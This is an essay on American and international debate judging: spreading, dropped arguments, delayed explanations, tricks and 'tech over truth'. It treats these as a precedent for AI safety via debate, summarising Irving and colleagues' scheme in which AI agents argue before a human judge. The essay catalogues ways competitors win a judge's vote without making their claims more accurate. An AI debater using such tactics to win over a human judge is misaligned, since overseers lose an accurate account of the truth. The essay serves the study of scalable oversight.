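# Does technique beat truth in competitive debate? Judging in academic debate as a precedent for AI debate

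## How does a competitive debate work, and what does the judge decide?

Competitive debate is a contest in which students argue for and against a set statement before a judge, who names a winner. Schools and universities run it, with coaches, leagues and national championships. The largest American school debate organisation serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026). The tournament assigns debaters a side, and most of them argue both sides of the same topic over a weekend.

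Winning depends on the judge's view of the debate, so students have good reason to learn what judges reward. Whether the habits that win also make a team's claims more accurate is a separate question. It has interested people outside education since *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge.

### A policy round

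Policy debate is an American format in which two teams of two read researched evidence aloud and argue about a topic that stays the same all year. The 2026–27 topic is that the United States federal government should establish national health insurance (Rostrum, 2026). The affirmative team proposes a specific plan under the topic, and the negative team argues against adopting it. The school times below come from the National Speech & Debate Association, and the college times come from the National Debate Tournament (2026), an American college championship.

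| Stage of the round | School (minutes) | College (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the negative | 3 | 3 |
| First negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the affirmative | 3 | 3 |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the negative | 3 | 3 |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the affirmative | 3 | 3 |
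| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Preparation time, per team | 8 | 10 |

Teams build their cases in the constructive speeches and argue over them in the rebuttals. *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, the transcript of an informal talk by a former high school debater, gives an example. The topic one year was greater economic or diplomatic engagement with China, and the debater's team proposed repealing the Wolf Amendment, which restricts space cooperation between the United States and China. In a simplified version of such a round, the first affirmative speaker argues that the two countries cooperate too little, that an accident will eventually happen, and that the two governments will fail to communicate and end up in a nuclear war.

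The first negative speaker answers with a "disadvantage", a harm the plan would cause. The speaker argues that cooperation would let China steal American technology, which would make war more likely. The negative may also offer a "counterplan", a rival proposal such as cooperating on drug policy instead. The second affirmative speaker then replies that American information security is good, that the dangerous tensions are the ones in space, and that cooperating on drug policy is no reason to avoid cooperating on space.

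After each constructive speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. This is the only time a team can directly demand an explanation from the other side, though the same talk describes debaters trying to say as little as possible in their answers.

Only a cross-examination separates the second negative constructive from the first negative rebuttal. The next affirmative speaker therefore has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of opposing speech, or six minutes to answer fifteen in college. In return, the affirmative speaks last. Both sides have the same total speaking time, 26 minutes each in school and 30 in college.

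Judges disregard new arguments in the rebuttals because the other side would have no adequate chance to respond, according to *Choosing a Winner* (2025), guidance for policy judges from NCFCA, a Christian league. Speaking last would be a large advantage if the last speaker could say anything new. Debaters may still offer new evidence for an earlier point and refute what an opponent has said, under the rules printed on the National Speech & Debate Association's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate Ballot*, which is for a one-against-one format. Some of the ban's effect can also be avoided. The speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* recalls stating a thesis vaguely early on and explaining it plainly only in the later speeches, when the opponents could no longer build a new case against it.

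Nobody can hold all of this in memory, so debaters and judges take notes on a grid that they call the flow. Each speech has its own column. NFHS's *Judging Policy Debate*, a set of training slides from the national federation of high school associations, recommends a separate sheet for each argument, with the full record of that argument on it. A sheet for the technology-theft disadvantage might look like this:

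| First negative | Second affirmative | Second negative | First affirmative rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation lets China steal technology | US information security is good | China is very good at stealing technology | US agencies have improved their defences |
| Stolen technology makes war more likely | | They never answered this | |

In the second row, the affirmative's speakers argued about whether theft would happen but never disputed that theft leads to war. Many judges would now treat that step as true, however doubtful it is.

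### Two other formats

British Parliamentary debate is the main international university format. Four teams of two debate, with two teams on each side. They learn the topic and their positions 15 minutes before the debate, and prepare without coaches or the internet. Each debater speaks once, for seven minutes. Between the first and last minutes of a speech, an opponent may offer a point of information, an interjection of up to 15 seconds that the speaker can accept or refuse. Judges rank the teams from first to fourth, so each team also competes with the other team on its own side. These are the rules in WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), the handbook of the World Universities Debating Championships. WUDC says later organisers have amended the handbook, most recently for the 2026 championship in Sofia.

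Lincoln-Douglas debate is an American format with one debater on each side and topics about what ought to be. The affirmative gives three speeches of six, four and three minutes, and the negative gives two of seven and six, so each side has a total of thirteen minutes. Debaters draw on works of philosophy as well as research about the topic.

### What the judge decides

One judge decides most policy rounds, and panels of three or five decide the important ones. At the National Debate Tournament, each judge must name one winner, either the affirmative or the negative. In a preliminary round, the judge must decide within two hours and 45 minutes of the official start. If the judge runs over, a coin toss replaces the decision, and its result is final.

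Judges score each speaker separately from choosing the winner. School ballots have a box for a "low-point win", in which the winning side earned fewer speaking points. The judge then writes the reasons for the decision. On a filled-in sample, the National Speech & Debate Association's *Policy Debate Ballot*, the judge votes for the negative and tells the affirmative that its advantages "need stronger link stories", meaning clearer steps from the plan to the promised benefit. The judge is criticizing the argument as the team presented it, and the plan might still have brought the benefit.

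NCFCA likewise tells judges to evaluate how well the teams debated each other, and not to dismiss an argument merely because they disagree with it. The National Speech & Debate Association comes closer to asking about truth when it defines the better Lincoln-Douglas debater as the one who proves their side "more valid as a general principle". But it also limits judges to the arguments the debaters made, and excludes both personal opinions and arguments the judges would have made in the debaters' place.

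Debate formats differ in how much of their own knowledge judges may use. NCFCA lets judges apply common sense. WUDC asks them to reason as an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone well informed but not a specialist, who sticks to the material presented unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. Even so, WUDC debaters cannot expect the judge to refute an implausible claim for them. In tabula rasa judging, judges set aside their own knowledge altogether. The speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* treats this as the rule in policy debate and concludes that debaters can say false things. The practice is probably less uniform than that, since NFHS lists tabula rasa as one of three standards a judge might apply.

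Judges do penalize one kind of falsehood. At the National Debate Tournament, a judge who finds that a team distorted or falsified its evidence must give that team a loss and the offending speaker zero points. Here the judge is checking a quotation against its source. Nobody checks the verdict against a known answer, and most topics don't have one. For example, nobody knows whether cooperation in space would prevent a nuclear war.

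In any round of a large tournament, some judges vote affirmative and others negative on the same topic, and a team may win in the morning arguing for a position it defeats in the afternoon. These ballots are consistent as judgments of which team debated better, though they would contradict one another as judgments about China policy.

### When technique beats truth

So a team can win with false claims, or lose with true ones, even when the judge has done nothing wrong. To test whether debaters' tactics cause this, we can say that technique beats truth when a tactic raises a team's chance of winning by some means other than making its claims more accurate. The ideal test would compare how often a team wins with and without the tactic while keeping the accuracy of its claims fixed. By this definition, technique beats truth if a team wins with an unchanged case because its opponents ran out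 of time, but not if it wins because it found a better study and corrected its case.

One example comes from *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, whose speaker recalls arguing that communication is impossible because every message needs a confirmation, which needs its own confirmation, and so on forever. The argument was not meant to win the debate by itself. It took 30 seconds to read at speed, and opponents who could not tell whether it would matter later might spend a minute answering it. The speaker adds that a good team would have dismissed it in five seconds, so the tactic worked only on weaker teams. This is one debater's recollection, with no record of how many rounds the argument helped win.

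The definition is deliberately broad. It includes speaking clearly, which raises the chance of winning without making any claim more accurate, and which hardly anyone objects to. A tactic that both sides use equally well may leave the more accurate side winning as often as before. A tactic is worrying when it gives more help to the side with the less accurate claims, and a researcher needs some measure of accuracy besides the ballot to detect that. Debaters use the phrase "tech over truth" in a slightly different sense, for a judge's policy of voting for whoever handled the arguments better, even when the judge thinks the winning claim is false.

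Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam marks are a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers start drilling them on past papers. Marks can then rise with little gain in knowledge.

A judge's vote has the same problem. If two people with no training explain what they believe, the more convincing one may well be the better informed. The vote is a poorer guide when teams have practised all year, because they have looked for anything that moves it and kept whatever worked. Better evidence can win a vote, but it is not always the easiest way to do so. Top school debaters spend about ten weeks of the summer at camps, according to *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, and its speaker says that when the rules are fixed and preparation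 is unlimited, people start optimizing, beginning with how fast they talk. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much worse a measure becomes under this pressure, and a weakened measure can still be worth using.

### Debate as a way to train AI

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a debate game for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn through self-play, competing against copies of themselves for the judge's verdict. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited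 passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that a person can assess, rather than compare every destination. In an idealised mathematical version, with perfect players and a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A judge who checks one agent's answer unaided can settle only those in NP, which most theorists believe is a smaller class. The scheme assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

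The first evidence in "AI Safety via Debate" came from an experiment without rhetoric. The judge, a program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to choose the pixels. A person judging speeches can make many more kinds of mistakes.

Tournament debate is a natural comparison for AI debate because it has the same main parts: two sides with opposite interests, a judge who depends heavily on what they choose to present, and a verdict that both have trained to win. Able competitors have also spent decades looking for weaknesses in the judging. But an AI agent picks its own answer, whereas a debater has to defend whatever side the tournament assigns. Irving and colleagues would also tell the judge to reward "the agent who said the most useful true thing", an instruction that few tournament judges would recognise.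 Still, if their premise held in tournaments, a team assigned the less accurate side should lose more often than an equally skilled team on the other side, and practice should not close the gap.

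## Why did debaters come to speak so fast?

Debaters speak fast because their speeches are timed and few judges penalize speed. They call it "spreading" when a debater speaks very fast to present more arguments and evidence than the other side can answer. Spreading is normal among strong policy teams, but newcomers tend to find it bewildering. *Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* (2021), a study of how outsiders react to fast debate, cites a Las Vegas reporter who heard the local university team in 2008 and wrote that the speaker breathed like a dolphin and that the speech "made no sense".

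### Speaking rates since 1949

The longest run of figures comes from the National Debate Tournament. Southworth, in *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, puts debaters at over 200 words a minute in 1949 and at 318 in 1990. Finalists were apparently no faster in 1968 than in 1949, and most of the increase came after that. *Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* summarizes measurements that Southworth and Kent Colbert published in 1981, in which the average for debaters in the final round rose from about 200 words a minute in 1968 to 270 in 1980. Colbert later found speeds of around 300 in 1985.

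For comparison, John Kerry averaged 167 words a minute in a presidential debate, according to Language Log's *Kennedy Speed*. Listeners can handle somewhat faster speech. *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* reports a 1966 experiment by Foulke and Sticht in which 100 college students adjusted the speed of recorded speech to suit themselves and chose an average of 207 words a minute. Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012), an essay by the former debate director Justin Eckstein, puts the limit of "passive comprehension" at around 210. Debaters were already close to that limit in 1949, and by 1990 they were about 50% over it.

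More recent figures are higher but less precise. Houston Press (2009) reported 360 words a minute in modern competitions, a Las Vegas newspaper reported nearly 400 for the local team in 2012, and Eckstein says that successful debaters sometimes reach 400. These are round numbers for fast speakers, and they don't show that the average in a final has risen since 1990. Coaches' memories also conflict. Cheshier, who directed debate at Georgia State University, wrote in the early 2000s that debate was no faster than it had been twenty years before. But Downes (2008), in *Fast Talking, Racism and the Faux Moon*, quotes a news article in which longtime coaches recalled debate getting even faster in the 1990s.

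### Did a Houston team invent it?

Mike Miller denies the popular story that he and David Seikel invented spreading, and insists that it was around a couple of years before their success, as Eckstein reports. The two debated for the University of Houston in the late 1960s. Houston finished second at the 1969 National Debate Tournament, where Seikel was top speaker, and Miller was top speaker the following year, according to the University of Houston's *Program History*.

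Accounts of the 1969 final, which Houston lost to Harvard, fit Miller's version better. Southworth, who was in the audience, remembers thinking the debate "fast", but says this of both teams, and Harvard read slightly more quotations than Houston. Joel Perwin, who debated for Harvard in that round, never mentions speed in his memoir, *1969 NDT*. He remembers how thoroughly Houston had prepared, with two steel file drawers devoted to Harvard alone, and how little this helped when Harvard ran a case about the CIA that Houston wasn't expecting. If Houston had brought a startling new technique to the final, Perwin would probably have remembered it.

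Complaints about debaters' delivery go back much further. In 1918 Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota, published an article called "Delivery in Debate" in a journal for speech teachers. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020), a post on a debate blog, found many of today's complaints in it. Lindsley's article is good evidence that fast delivery annoyed people long before Houston, but not that anyone was spreading in the modern sense. As far as anyone has reported, Lindsley had no measured speaking rates to compare with later ones, and a speaker could have seemed hurried in 1918 at well under 200 words a minute.

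Overloading an opponent is an old idea too. *The Counterfeit Presentment*, a history of disputes over debate judging, describes an early contest that Columbia lost to the University of Chicago because the judges thought Columbia had presented more evidence than any team could reasonably be expected to answer. A modern policy debate judge would be more likely to blame Chicago for failing to answer it.

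So it may make more sense to ask why the tactic became useful than who thought of it. *Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* points to two changes around 1968. Debaters increasingly treated the activity as a game that trained critical thinking rather than as practice in public speaking. The National Debate Tournament also changed its rules to make cross-examination standard and to set a fixed amount of preparation time between speeches. Teams that could research several positions, and had time during the round to plan what to say, ended up with more material than would fit in a speech. This explanation is plausible and matches the timing of the measured increase in speaking speed, but the study notes that the exact cause is hard to isolate.

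### Why neither side slows down

A debater speaking at 318 words a minute can say 2,862 words in a nine-minute speech, compared with 1,800 at 200 words a minute. The slower speaker would need more than fourteen minutes to say as much.

The difference matters most in the first affirmative rebuttal, with its six minutes to answer fifteen in college. Suppose each team can choose between the speed of 1949 and the speed of 1990. The affirmative's problem then looks like this:

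| Negative's speed | Affirmative's speed | Words to answer | Words available | Words to answer per word available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 |
| 318 | 200 | 4,770 | 1,200 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 318 | 3,000 | 1,908 | 1.6 |
| 318 | 318 | 4,770 | 1,908 | 2.5 |

Each team is better off speaking fast, whatever the other does. But when both speed up, the ratio returns to 2.5, where it was when both were slow, so neither gains an advantage. Everyone in the room just has to talk or listen 59% faster. A team that then slows down by itself faces four words for every one it can say, and it will probably leave some arguments unanswered.

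Cheshier calls this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each person's sensible choice makes things worse for everyone. McCrady, a high school coach in Maryland, argues similarly in *Speed in L/D* that opponents who want to win have to speed up to address everything a fast talker has said. But many debaters enjoy going fast, and The 3NR compares the appeal to that of hardcore punk.

Judges could stop the race by voting against fast teams, but Cheshier says that the vast majority won't do so merely because a team was fast, and that no individual judge has much direct interest in slowing things down. Objecting during the round doesn't get debaters far either, because many judges will think that a speaker who spent twenty seconds complaining should have answered another argument instead. For years Cheshier recommended the bolder response of refusing to answer an unintelligible argument and telling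 the judge that voting on it would reward incomprehensibility, but had never seen a student try it.

McCrady's theory is that judges react to fast speech in three ways. Some can follow it and expect the debaters to follow it too. Some resent it and criticize the speaker. Others can't follow it but refuse to penalize it, and even give the speaker credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage. McCrady had watched a Lincoln-Douglas debater win a district round at over 200 words a minute against an opponent who spoke at little more than half that speed and tried hard to answer everything. McCrady wasn't judging and could only guess at the reason for the decision. If judges in the third group are common, some teams are winning with arguments that the judges who voted for them didn't understand.

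Debaters can fit more words into a speech only by speaking faster, but they can also make each argument in fewer words, which Cheshier thinks is usually more worth working on. One exercise is to repeat a rebuttal, making the same arguments in thirty fewer seconds. Cheshier also tells slower teams to give their four best answers instead of all fifteen they have prepared, and to be noticeably clearer than the opposition. On this view, fast teams win partly because they expose poor preparation, since a speaker who is ready for five or six arguments will struggle to answer fifteen. The team with more prepared answers is more skilled in this respect, but its claims are not necessarily more accurate.

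### How speakers and judges cope

Debaters use drills to learn to speak fast. The novelist Ben Lerner, who placed sixth in Lincoln-Douglas at the 1997 national school tournament, describes some of them in *The Topeka School* (2019), in a passage that The 3NR reprints. Students read aloud with a pen between their teeth, which makes the tongue work harder and exaggerates each sound. They also read evidence backwards, to get used to pronouncing words without stopping to comprehend them. The blogger ratblurt959, in *Understanding the Spread*, cites a list of training exercises that likewise recommends reading "words without understanding what those words are saying". Debaters may well have studied the evidence beforehand, but they use this exercise to train themselves not to think about it while they speak.

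Coaches disagree about whether speed drills are worthwhile. Cheshier recalls a former Northwestern coach who sneered at students for complaining about fast opponents and told them to do the drills. A coach at Wake Forest thought the drills were a waste of time and preferred students to practise speaking with passion. Cheshier worries that students who push for speed easily become incomprehensible.

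Judges keep up because they don't need to catch every word. Debaters read their evidence in units called cards, each with a one-line summary, a citation and a quotation. Eckstein explains that a trained listener can hear which part is being read, because the speaker reads the summary more slowly and in a deeper tone, then speeds up for the quotation. The judge writes the summary on the flow in shorthand and listens for the next change of tone. The judge can miss much of what the speaker says in between without leaving a gap in the notes.

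Judges can also read what they failed to hear. When Southworth debated in the 1960s, judges did not look at the evidence after the round. By 1975 nearly all of them read some of it before deciding. In 1996 Southworth imagined debaters sending their arguments and evidence by computer to the judge and the opposition at the same moment, and asked, "who needs to talk?" Policy teams now commonly email their opponents and the judge a speech document, with the text of the evidence they plan to read, before they begin speaking. This usefully lets opponents check quotations, but it also removes one of the few penalties for mumbling, since a judge who can see the words has less reason to insist on hearing them. The document helps less with answers that speakers improvise, which are common in rebuttals.

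### The arguments for and against

Robert Rowland, a professor of communication at the University of Kansas who won the National Debate Tournament in 1976, defended fast talking in the Lawrence Journal-World's *In debate, it's good to have a lot to say* (2006). He argued mainly that debaters talk fast because they have a lot to say, and that beating Harvard or Dartmouth takes strong positions and plenty of evidence. He compared their specialized language to that of doctors in an emergency, who don't explain their orders in long paragraphs, and said that debaters speak normally elsewhere.

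The comparison with doctors is useful but limited. Medical staff share a task and fail at it when they misunderstand an order, but a debater may gain when an opponent misunderstands an argument.

*Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* summarizes another defense, that students learn more from a debate with many arguments because they have to decide which ones matter, weigh outcomes against each other and concede points they don't need to win. They also do a great deal of research. The study likens a season's work by one team member to a master's thesis, and Southworth thinks the coaches of the 1940s would have admired modern debaters' depth of knowledge, if not their ability to communicate it. Even if students do learn more this way, the judge's decision may be no more accurate.

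Critics mostly object that ordinary people can't follow fast debate. In the early 1960s broadcasters showed college debates on television on Saturday afternoons, according to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News* (2020). A debate at 318 words a minute would probably not draw a general audience. McCrady had served on a jury and admired a prosecutor who laid out the case slowly enough for every juror to follow, and could think of no use for speed talking in real life beyond auctions and the disclaimers at the end of commercials. Even within debate, speed works only with some judges. In Lerner's novel, highly ranked teams that misread a lay judge, one with no debate training, are eliminated in the early rounds for "speaking drivel".

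Listeners who can't follow the arguments may still form strong opinions of the speakers. *Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* compares press reactions to two teams that both spread, and concludes that race shaped what people heard. Commentators praised a white team from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and one likened its debating to chess. When two Black women from Towson University won a national championship in 2014, hostile commentators called their speech mad or savage. The comparison is imperfect because much of the praise came from Las Vegas newspapers writing about the home team, while the Towson debate was itself about race and drew national political commentary. Still, some of the remarks about Towson were openly racist, and commentators in both cases judged reasoning they had not understood.

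The same study counts incomprehensibility as a benefit. Students argue for positions they don't hold, and speaking too fast for outsiders to follow gives them some privacy to try out unpopular ideas. But it also makes outsiders who know the subject less likely to catch a false claim.

The criticism that bears most directly on accuracy comes from Eckstein, who argues that at these speeds nobody has time to assess the credibility of each piece of evidence, so debaters assume it is true and value it by how much it could help them win. They may even prefer an obscure argument to a more probable one, because the other side is less likely to have an answer ready. Rowland would presumably reply that a judge who hears more evidence has more information on which to base a decision. The two sides of a college debate speak for a total of one hour, or 12,000 words at 200 words a minute and 19,080 at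 318. Neither Rowland nor Eckstein compares decisions in fast and slow debates on the same question, so it remains unclear whether the extra 7,000 words help judges.

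## Why does an unanswered argument count as true?

Debaters have a duty, called the burden of rejoinder, to answer each other's arguments. They call an unanswered argument "dropped." *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* (Jacobs, 2020) quotes a 2008 debate guide by R. E. Edwards, in which an argument is "assumed by the judge to be true unless and until" the other team answers it.

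Fast speech would be far less useful without this convention. A team that made thirty arguments would gain little from the ten its opponents missed if the judge then threw out the bad ones.

### One dropped argument, from first mention to decision

Snider (2008), in *The Code of the Debater*, a textbook for new policy debaters, prints a sample flow in which one unanswered argument decides an issue. The negative argues that the plan will cause a war, and the second affirmative speaker gives six answers. The negative responds to all of them except the fourth, which is marked "NOTHING SAID". Snider doesn't say what the answers are, so the table below uses invented ones from the debate about space cooperation with China.

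| Speech | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| First negative constructive | Argues that cooperation lets China steal American technology, which makes war more likely |
| Second affirmative constructive | Gives six answers, of which the fourth is a single line: China already has this technology |
| Second negative constructive | Rebuts five answers and skips the fourth |
| First affirmative rebuttal | Points out the gap and explains that China gains nothing by stealing what it already has |
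| Second negative rebuttal | Disputes the fourth answer for the first time |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | Tells the judge that this reply came too late to count |

The judge might then tell the teams that the fourth answer seemed doubtful, but the negative had thirteen minutes to dispute it and never did. The judge would therefore accept that China has nothing to gain from theft, which removes the risk of war. The affirmative's promised benefits remain, so it wins. The speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* describes real decisions similarly. A judge may call an argument very dumb and vote for it anyway, because the other side "did not say Not Not A, so Not A wins here."

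Teams point out unanswered arguments to the judge. Snider advises the second negative speaker to begin with any major argument the affirmative has dropped, and to stress that the mistake has already decided the debate. Debaters also have to "extend" a dropped argument by reminding the judge of it in later speeches. If they forget, the argument becomes a double drop, meaning that one team never answered it and the other never mentioned it again. Jacobs says textbooks give judges no clear guidance on whether such an argument still counts.

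### Why silence counts as agreement

The convention has a reasonable basis in ordinary conversation. Jacobs, who studies argumentation at the University of Illinois, points out that people generally take a statement as accepted unless somebody objects. In a debate only the opponent is supposed to object, since the judge doesn't argue for either side. Each team therefore has a duty to challenge whatever it doesn't accept. Even a very weak argument needs a reply, if only to say that it is too weak to need a longer one.

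The burden of rejoinder also gives debaters a strong reason to listen. In the early twentieth century many of them recited memorized speeches and barely responded to each other. Jacobs quotes a 1944 textbook that compared such a debate to "two parallel lines that meet only at infinity". By the 1970s, every speech after the first consisted mainly of replies to the other side. Coaches and judges had wanted this for decades, because a claim that has survived determined criticism deserves more trust than one that nobody has attacked.

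But an opponent's silence is good evidence for a claim only if the opponent had the skill and time to answer it. Silence from a debater with twelve seconds left is very little evidence. Jacobs imagines ideal debaters with enough competence, motivation and time to continue until they run out of objections. Tournament debaters usually run out of time first, and the gap on the flow looks the same whether they ran out of time or objections.

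In a passage from *The Topeka School*, reprinted in The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), Ben Lerner compares dropped arguments to the fine print in contracts and the rapid warnings at the end of drug commercials. In this comparison, customers who complain later have already conceded the point by not raising it when the company disclosed it, and "It's no excuse that you didn't have the time."

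One safeguard is supposed to exclude the silliest arguments. According to Jacobs, an argument only needs an answer if it seems adequate on its face, meaning that a reasonable judge would accept it if nobody objected. However, the debaters enforce this requirement themselves, so a silly argument still counts as true unless the opponent points out that it is inadequate.

### How many arguments does a team have to drop?

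Even well-prepared teams drop arguments because they don't have time to answer them all. In a school policy round, the negative speaks for 13 minutes, interrupted only by a cross-examination, and the first affirmative rebuttal then lasts five minutes. Suppose the negative makes a point every 30 seconds and each answer takes 20 seconds, which are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. The negative makes 26 points, and the affirmative speaker can answer 15 and has to drop 11.

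| Who speaks twice as fast | Points made | Points answered | Points dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| Negative only | 52 | 15 | 37 |
| Affirmative only | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Both sides | 52 | 30 | 22 |

When both sides double their speed, the affirmative still drops about 42% of the points, but the number dropped rises from 11 to 22. If one dropped argument can decide the round, the negative has twice as many to choose from.

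The affirmative also chooses which points to leave unanswered. Cheshier says in *Giving Better 1AR's*, a guide to the first affirmative rebuttal, that nobody can extend every claim in this speech. Speakers have to know which arguments they can safely concede and which would lose the debate at once. The second kind includes "topicality", the charge that the plan falls outside the year's topic, and "turns", which make a team's own argument a reason to vote against it. Dropping eleven minor points may do no harm, but missing one turn can lose the debate even if the speaker answers 25 other points.

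Experienced teams also save time by grouping arguments and answering them together. If each 20-second answer in the model covered two points, the affirmative would answer all 26 and have 40 seconds left. Cheshier recommends grouping but warns that speakers who group too much tend to repeat earlier claims without developing them.

Mistakes in the first affirmative rebuttal are hard to repair, because judges expect to ignore new or revived claims in the last affirmative speech. Cheshier, an experienced coach, thought that technical problems in the first rebuttal decided too many rounds, though this is an impression rather than a count. A team that drops an important argument may well have been losing anyway.

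Teams sometimes concede a claim on purpose. In one of Snider's examples, the affirmative wants to spend heavily on alternative energy, and the negative argues that this would draw money away from housing. The affirmative answers that taxes will pay for the plan, so it won't compete with housing for loans. If the negative would rather spend its time on other arguments, it can agree, and the housing argument becomes irrelevant. Both teams now accept that taxes will pay for the plan, but the negative agreed only because it was convenient, and the judge has no reason to think that either team believes it.

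### Arguments that cost more to answer than to make

Some arguments are quick to state and slow to refute. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* gives the example of defining happiness as the absence of suffering. If nobody existed, nobody would suffer, so the definition implies that human extinction would be the happiest possible outcome. It takes a few seconds to say this and much longer to explain what is wrong with the definition.

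Suppose one of the model's 26 points is the same speaker's argument that communication is impossible. A flustered affirmative that spends 60 seconds on it has 240 seconds left, enough for 12 other answers, so it drops 13 points instead of 11. An affirmative that dismisses it in five seconds still drops only 11, and the other side may then abandon the argument. The speaker recalls that opponents tended to abandon a silly argument when the speaker's team called it "obviously dumb".

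Vague claims can be even harder to answer than silly ones. If a team says that capitalism causes wars, its opponents can reply that wars have become less common, but no statistic can answer the claim that capitalism makes people's lives less valuable in ways they don't notice. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* draws the general lesson that claims do better when nobody can show them to be false. If so, the burden of rejoinder may favour claims that are hard to test, whether or not they are true.

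### Explaining the argument after the deadline

A team that keeps its thesis vague until the rebuttals can turn a passing phrase into a dropped argument. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* quotes a speech that mentioned the "death drive" in a single sentence, which explained this psychoanalytic term as the repeated enjoyment of failing to get what one wants. If opponents ignored that sentence, the team could later claim they had conceded the death drive. It could then argue that its opponents enjoyed failing, so they didn't really want to save the world and deserved to lose as hypocrites.

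The speaker claims to have used psychoanalysis in every round and won 95% of them. Surprise can't explain all of this. The speaker was, by some estimates, among the top 20 high school debaters, and would have won most rounds with other arguments too. Opponents also came to expect psychoanalysis and began attacking it in their first speech, which apparently didn't help them much.

Teams held back material for later speeches long before anyone used psychoanalysis in debate. Some early contests gave each side a total amount of time to divide among its speeches as it liked. Affirmative teams said very little at first and then overwhelmed the negative at the end, a tactic now called sandbagging. According to Jacobs, this had annoyed people enough by the 1920s that organizers introduced time limits for individual speeches. Teams could still leave their explanations for later speeches.

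Unclear speech can have the same effect even when it isn't planned. Cheshier calls it a "dark secret" of elite debate that a garbled first affirmative rebuttal can help the affirmative. The negative doesn't want to spend its preparation time working out what the speaker said, and the last affirmative speaker can then supply a convenient interpretation. Cheshier still advises against it, because judges usually recognize the reinterpretation as new and lower the speaker's score.

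### Tricks

In Lincoln-Douglas debate, some students specialize in arguments meant to go unanswered. *Trix Are Not for Kids*, in which a debater defends the practice, defines a trick as "a quick argument that, if dropped, could end the round". One example is the claim that the judge should decide the debate after the first affirmative speech. The negative hasn't spoken by then, so if it later fails to answer the claim, the affirmative can claim to have won already. Even the debater defending tricks says that nobody genuinely believes such a claim.

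Many tricks are "theory spikes", short claims about how debates ought to work that a debater inserts in an early speech. In *Tech and Truth*, Engel (2021) examines the claim that the affirmative should choose the standard by which the judge weighs the arguments, because the negative has a seven-minute speech and the affirmative has only four minutes to reply. Engel replies that these time limits would equally support any other advantage for the affirmative. The spike includes no reason why choosing the standard is the right compensation. A listener may not notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two accurate statements before it, especially when the debater is speaking fast.

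*Trix Are Not for Kids* defends tricks mainly as training. Debaters can prepare written answers to most arguments, but tricks are too small and too numerous for that, so students have to improvise. Tricks also give small schools without large research files a better chance against big ones. The essay admits that people who use tricks hide them in "mountains of text" and overwhelm novices, and that many rely on them instead of learning basic skills. The benefits it lists have little to do with reaching the right decision, since a debate can be good practice even when the winning claim is one that neither debater believes.

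Judges can make hidden arguments more effective without meaning to. Truf, a debate coach who answers students' questions online, describes judges who take notes from the emailed speech document instead of from what they hear. Students often ask Truf what to do when a speaker is unintelligible but the judge may be reading along. If they answer only what they heard, they may drop arguments that the judge has read, but if they answer the document, they may waste time on arguments that the speaker never read aloud. Some teams leave an important argument out of the document and say it quickly, so that an opponent who relies on the text will miss it. Debaters now use part of cross-examination to ask whether they have missed anything. Truf wants judges to say in advance how they take notes, which would at least tell both teams what they have to answer.

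### The case for and against tech over truth

Engel contrasts judges who follow tech over truth with "truth" judges, who may ignore a dropped argument that seems false or unimportant. Most judges are somewhere in between.

The main argument for tech over truth is that judges make mistakes too. A judge who throws out claims that seem false will sometimes throw out true ones, and will probably do so more often when the claims are politically unwelcome. Engel warns judges against excusing a missing answer when they agree with the speaker. Another judge could do the same for a debater defending Donald Trump, and students would learn to state a popular thesis and let the judge fill in the rest. The idea is much older than the phrase. Jacobs quotes a 1951 textbook that says judges of the first debates between colleges were told to consider the merits of the debate and not those of the question.

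Critics say this restraint makes absurd claims worth presenting. McCordick (2017), a former high school debater, blames the treatment of dropped arguments for claims that a new retirement programme would trigger a nuclear war or that crowded prisons would destroy the ozone layer. Debaters usually reach such endings through a chain of causes. If a chain has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of happening. But if the other side drops the argument, a judge may treat the disaster as certain, and hardly any benefit of a plan can outweigh a certain nuclear war.

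A reader who had judged debates for eight years replied to McCordick that no rule requires judges to give every argument equal value, and blamed the judges who act as if there were one. Some judges may have felt they had little choice. Jacobs quotes a 1975 complaint that judges were letting themselves be "programmed by the flowsheet", some in the name of fairness and others for fear of looking old-fashioned.

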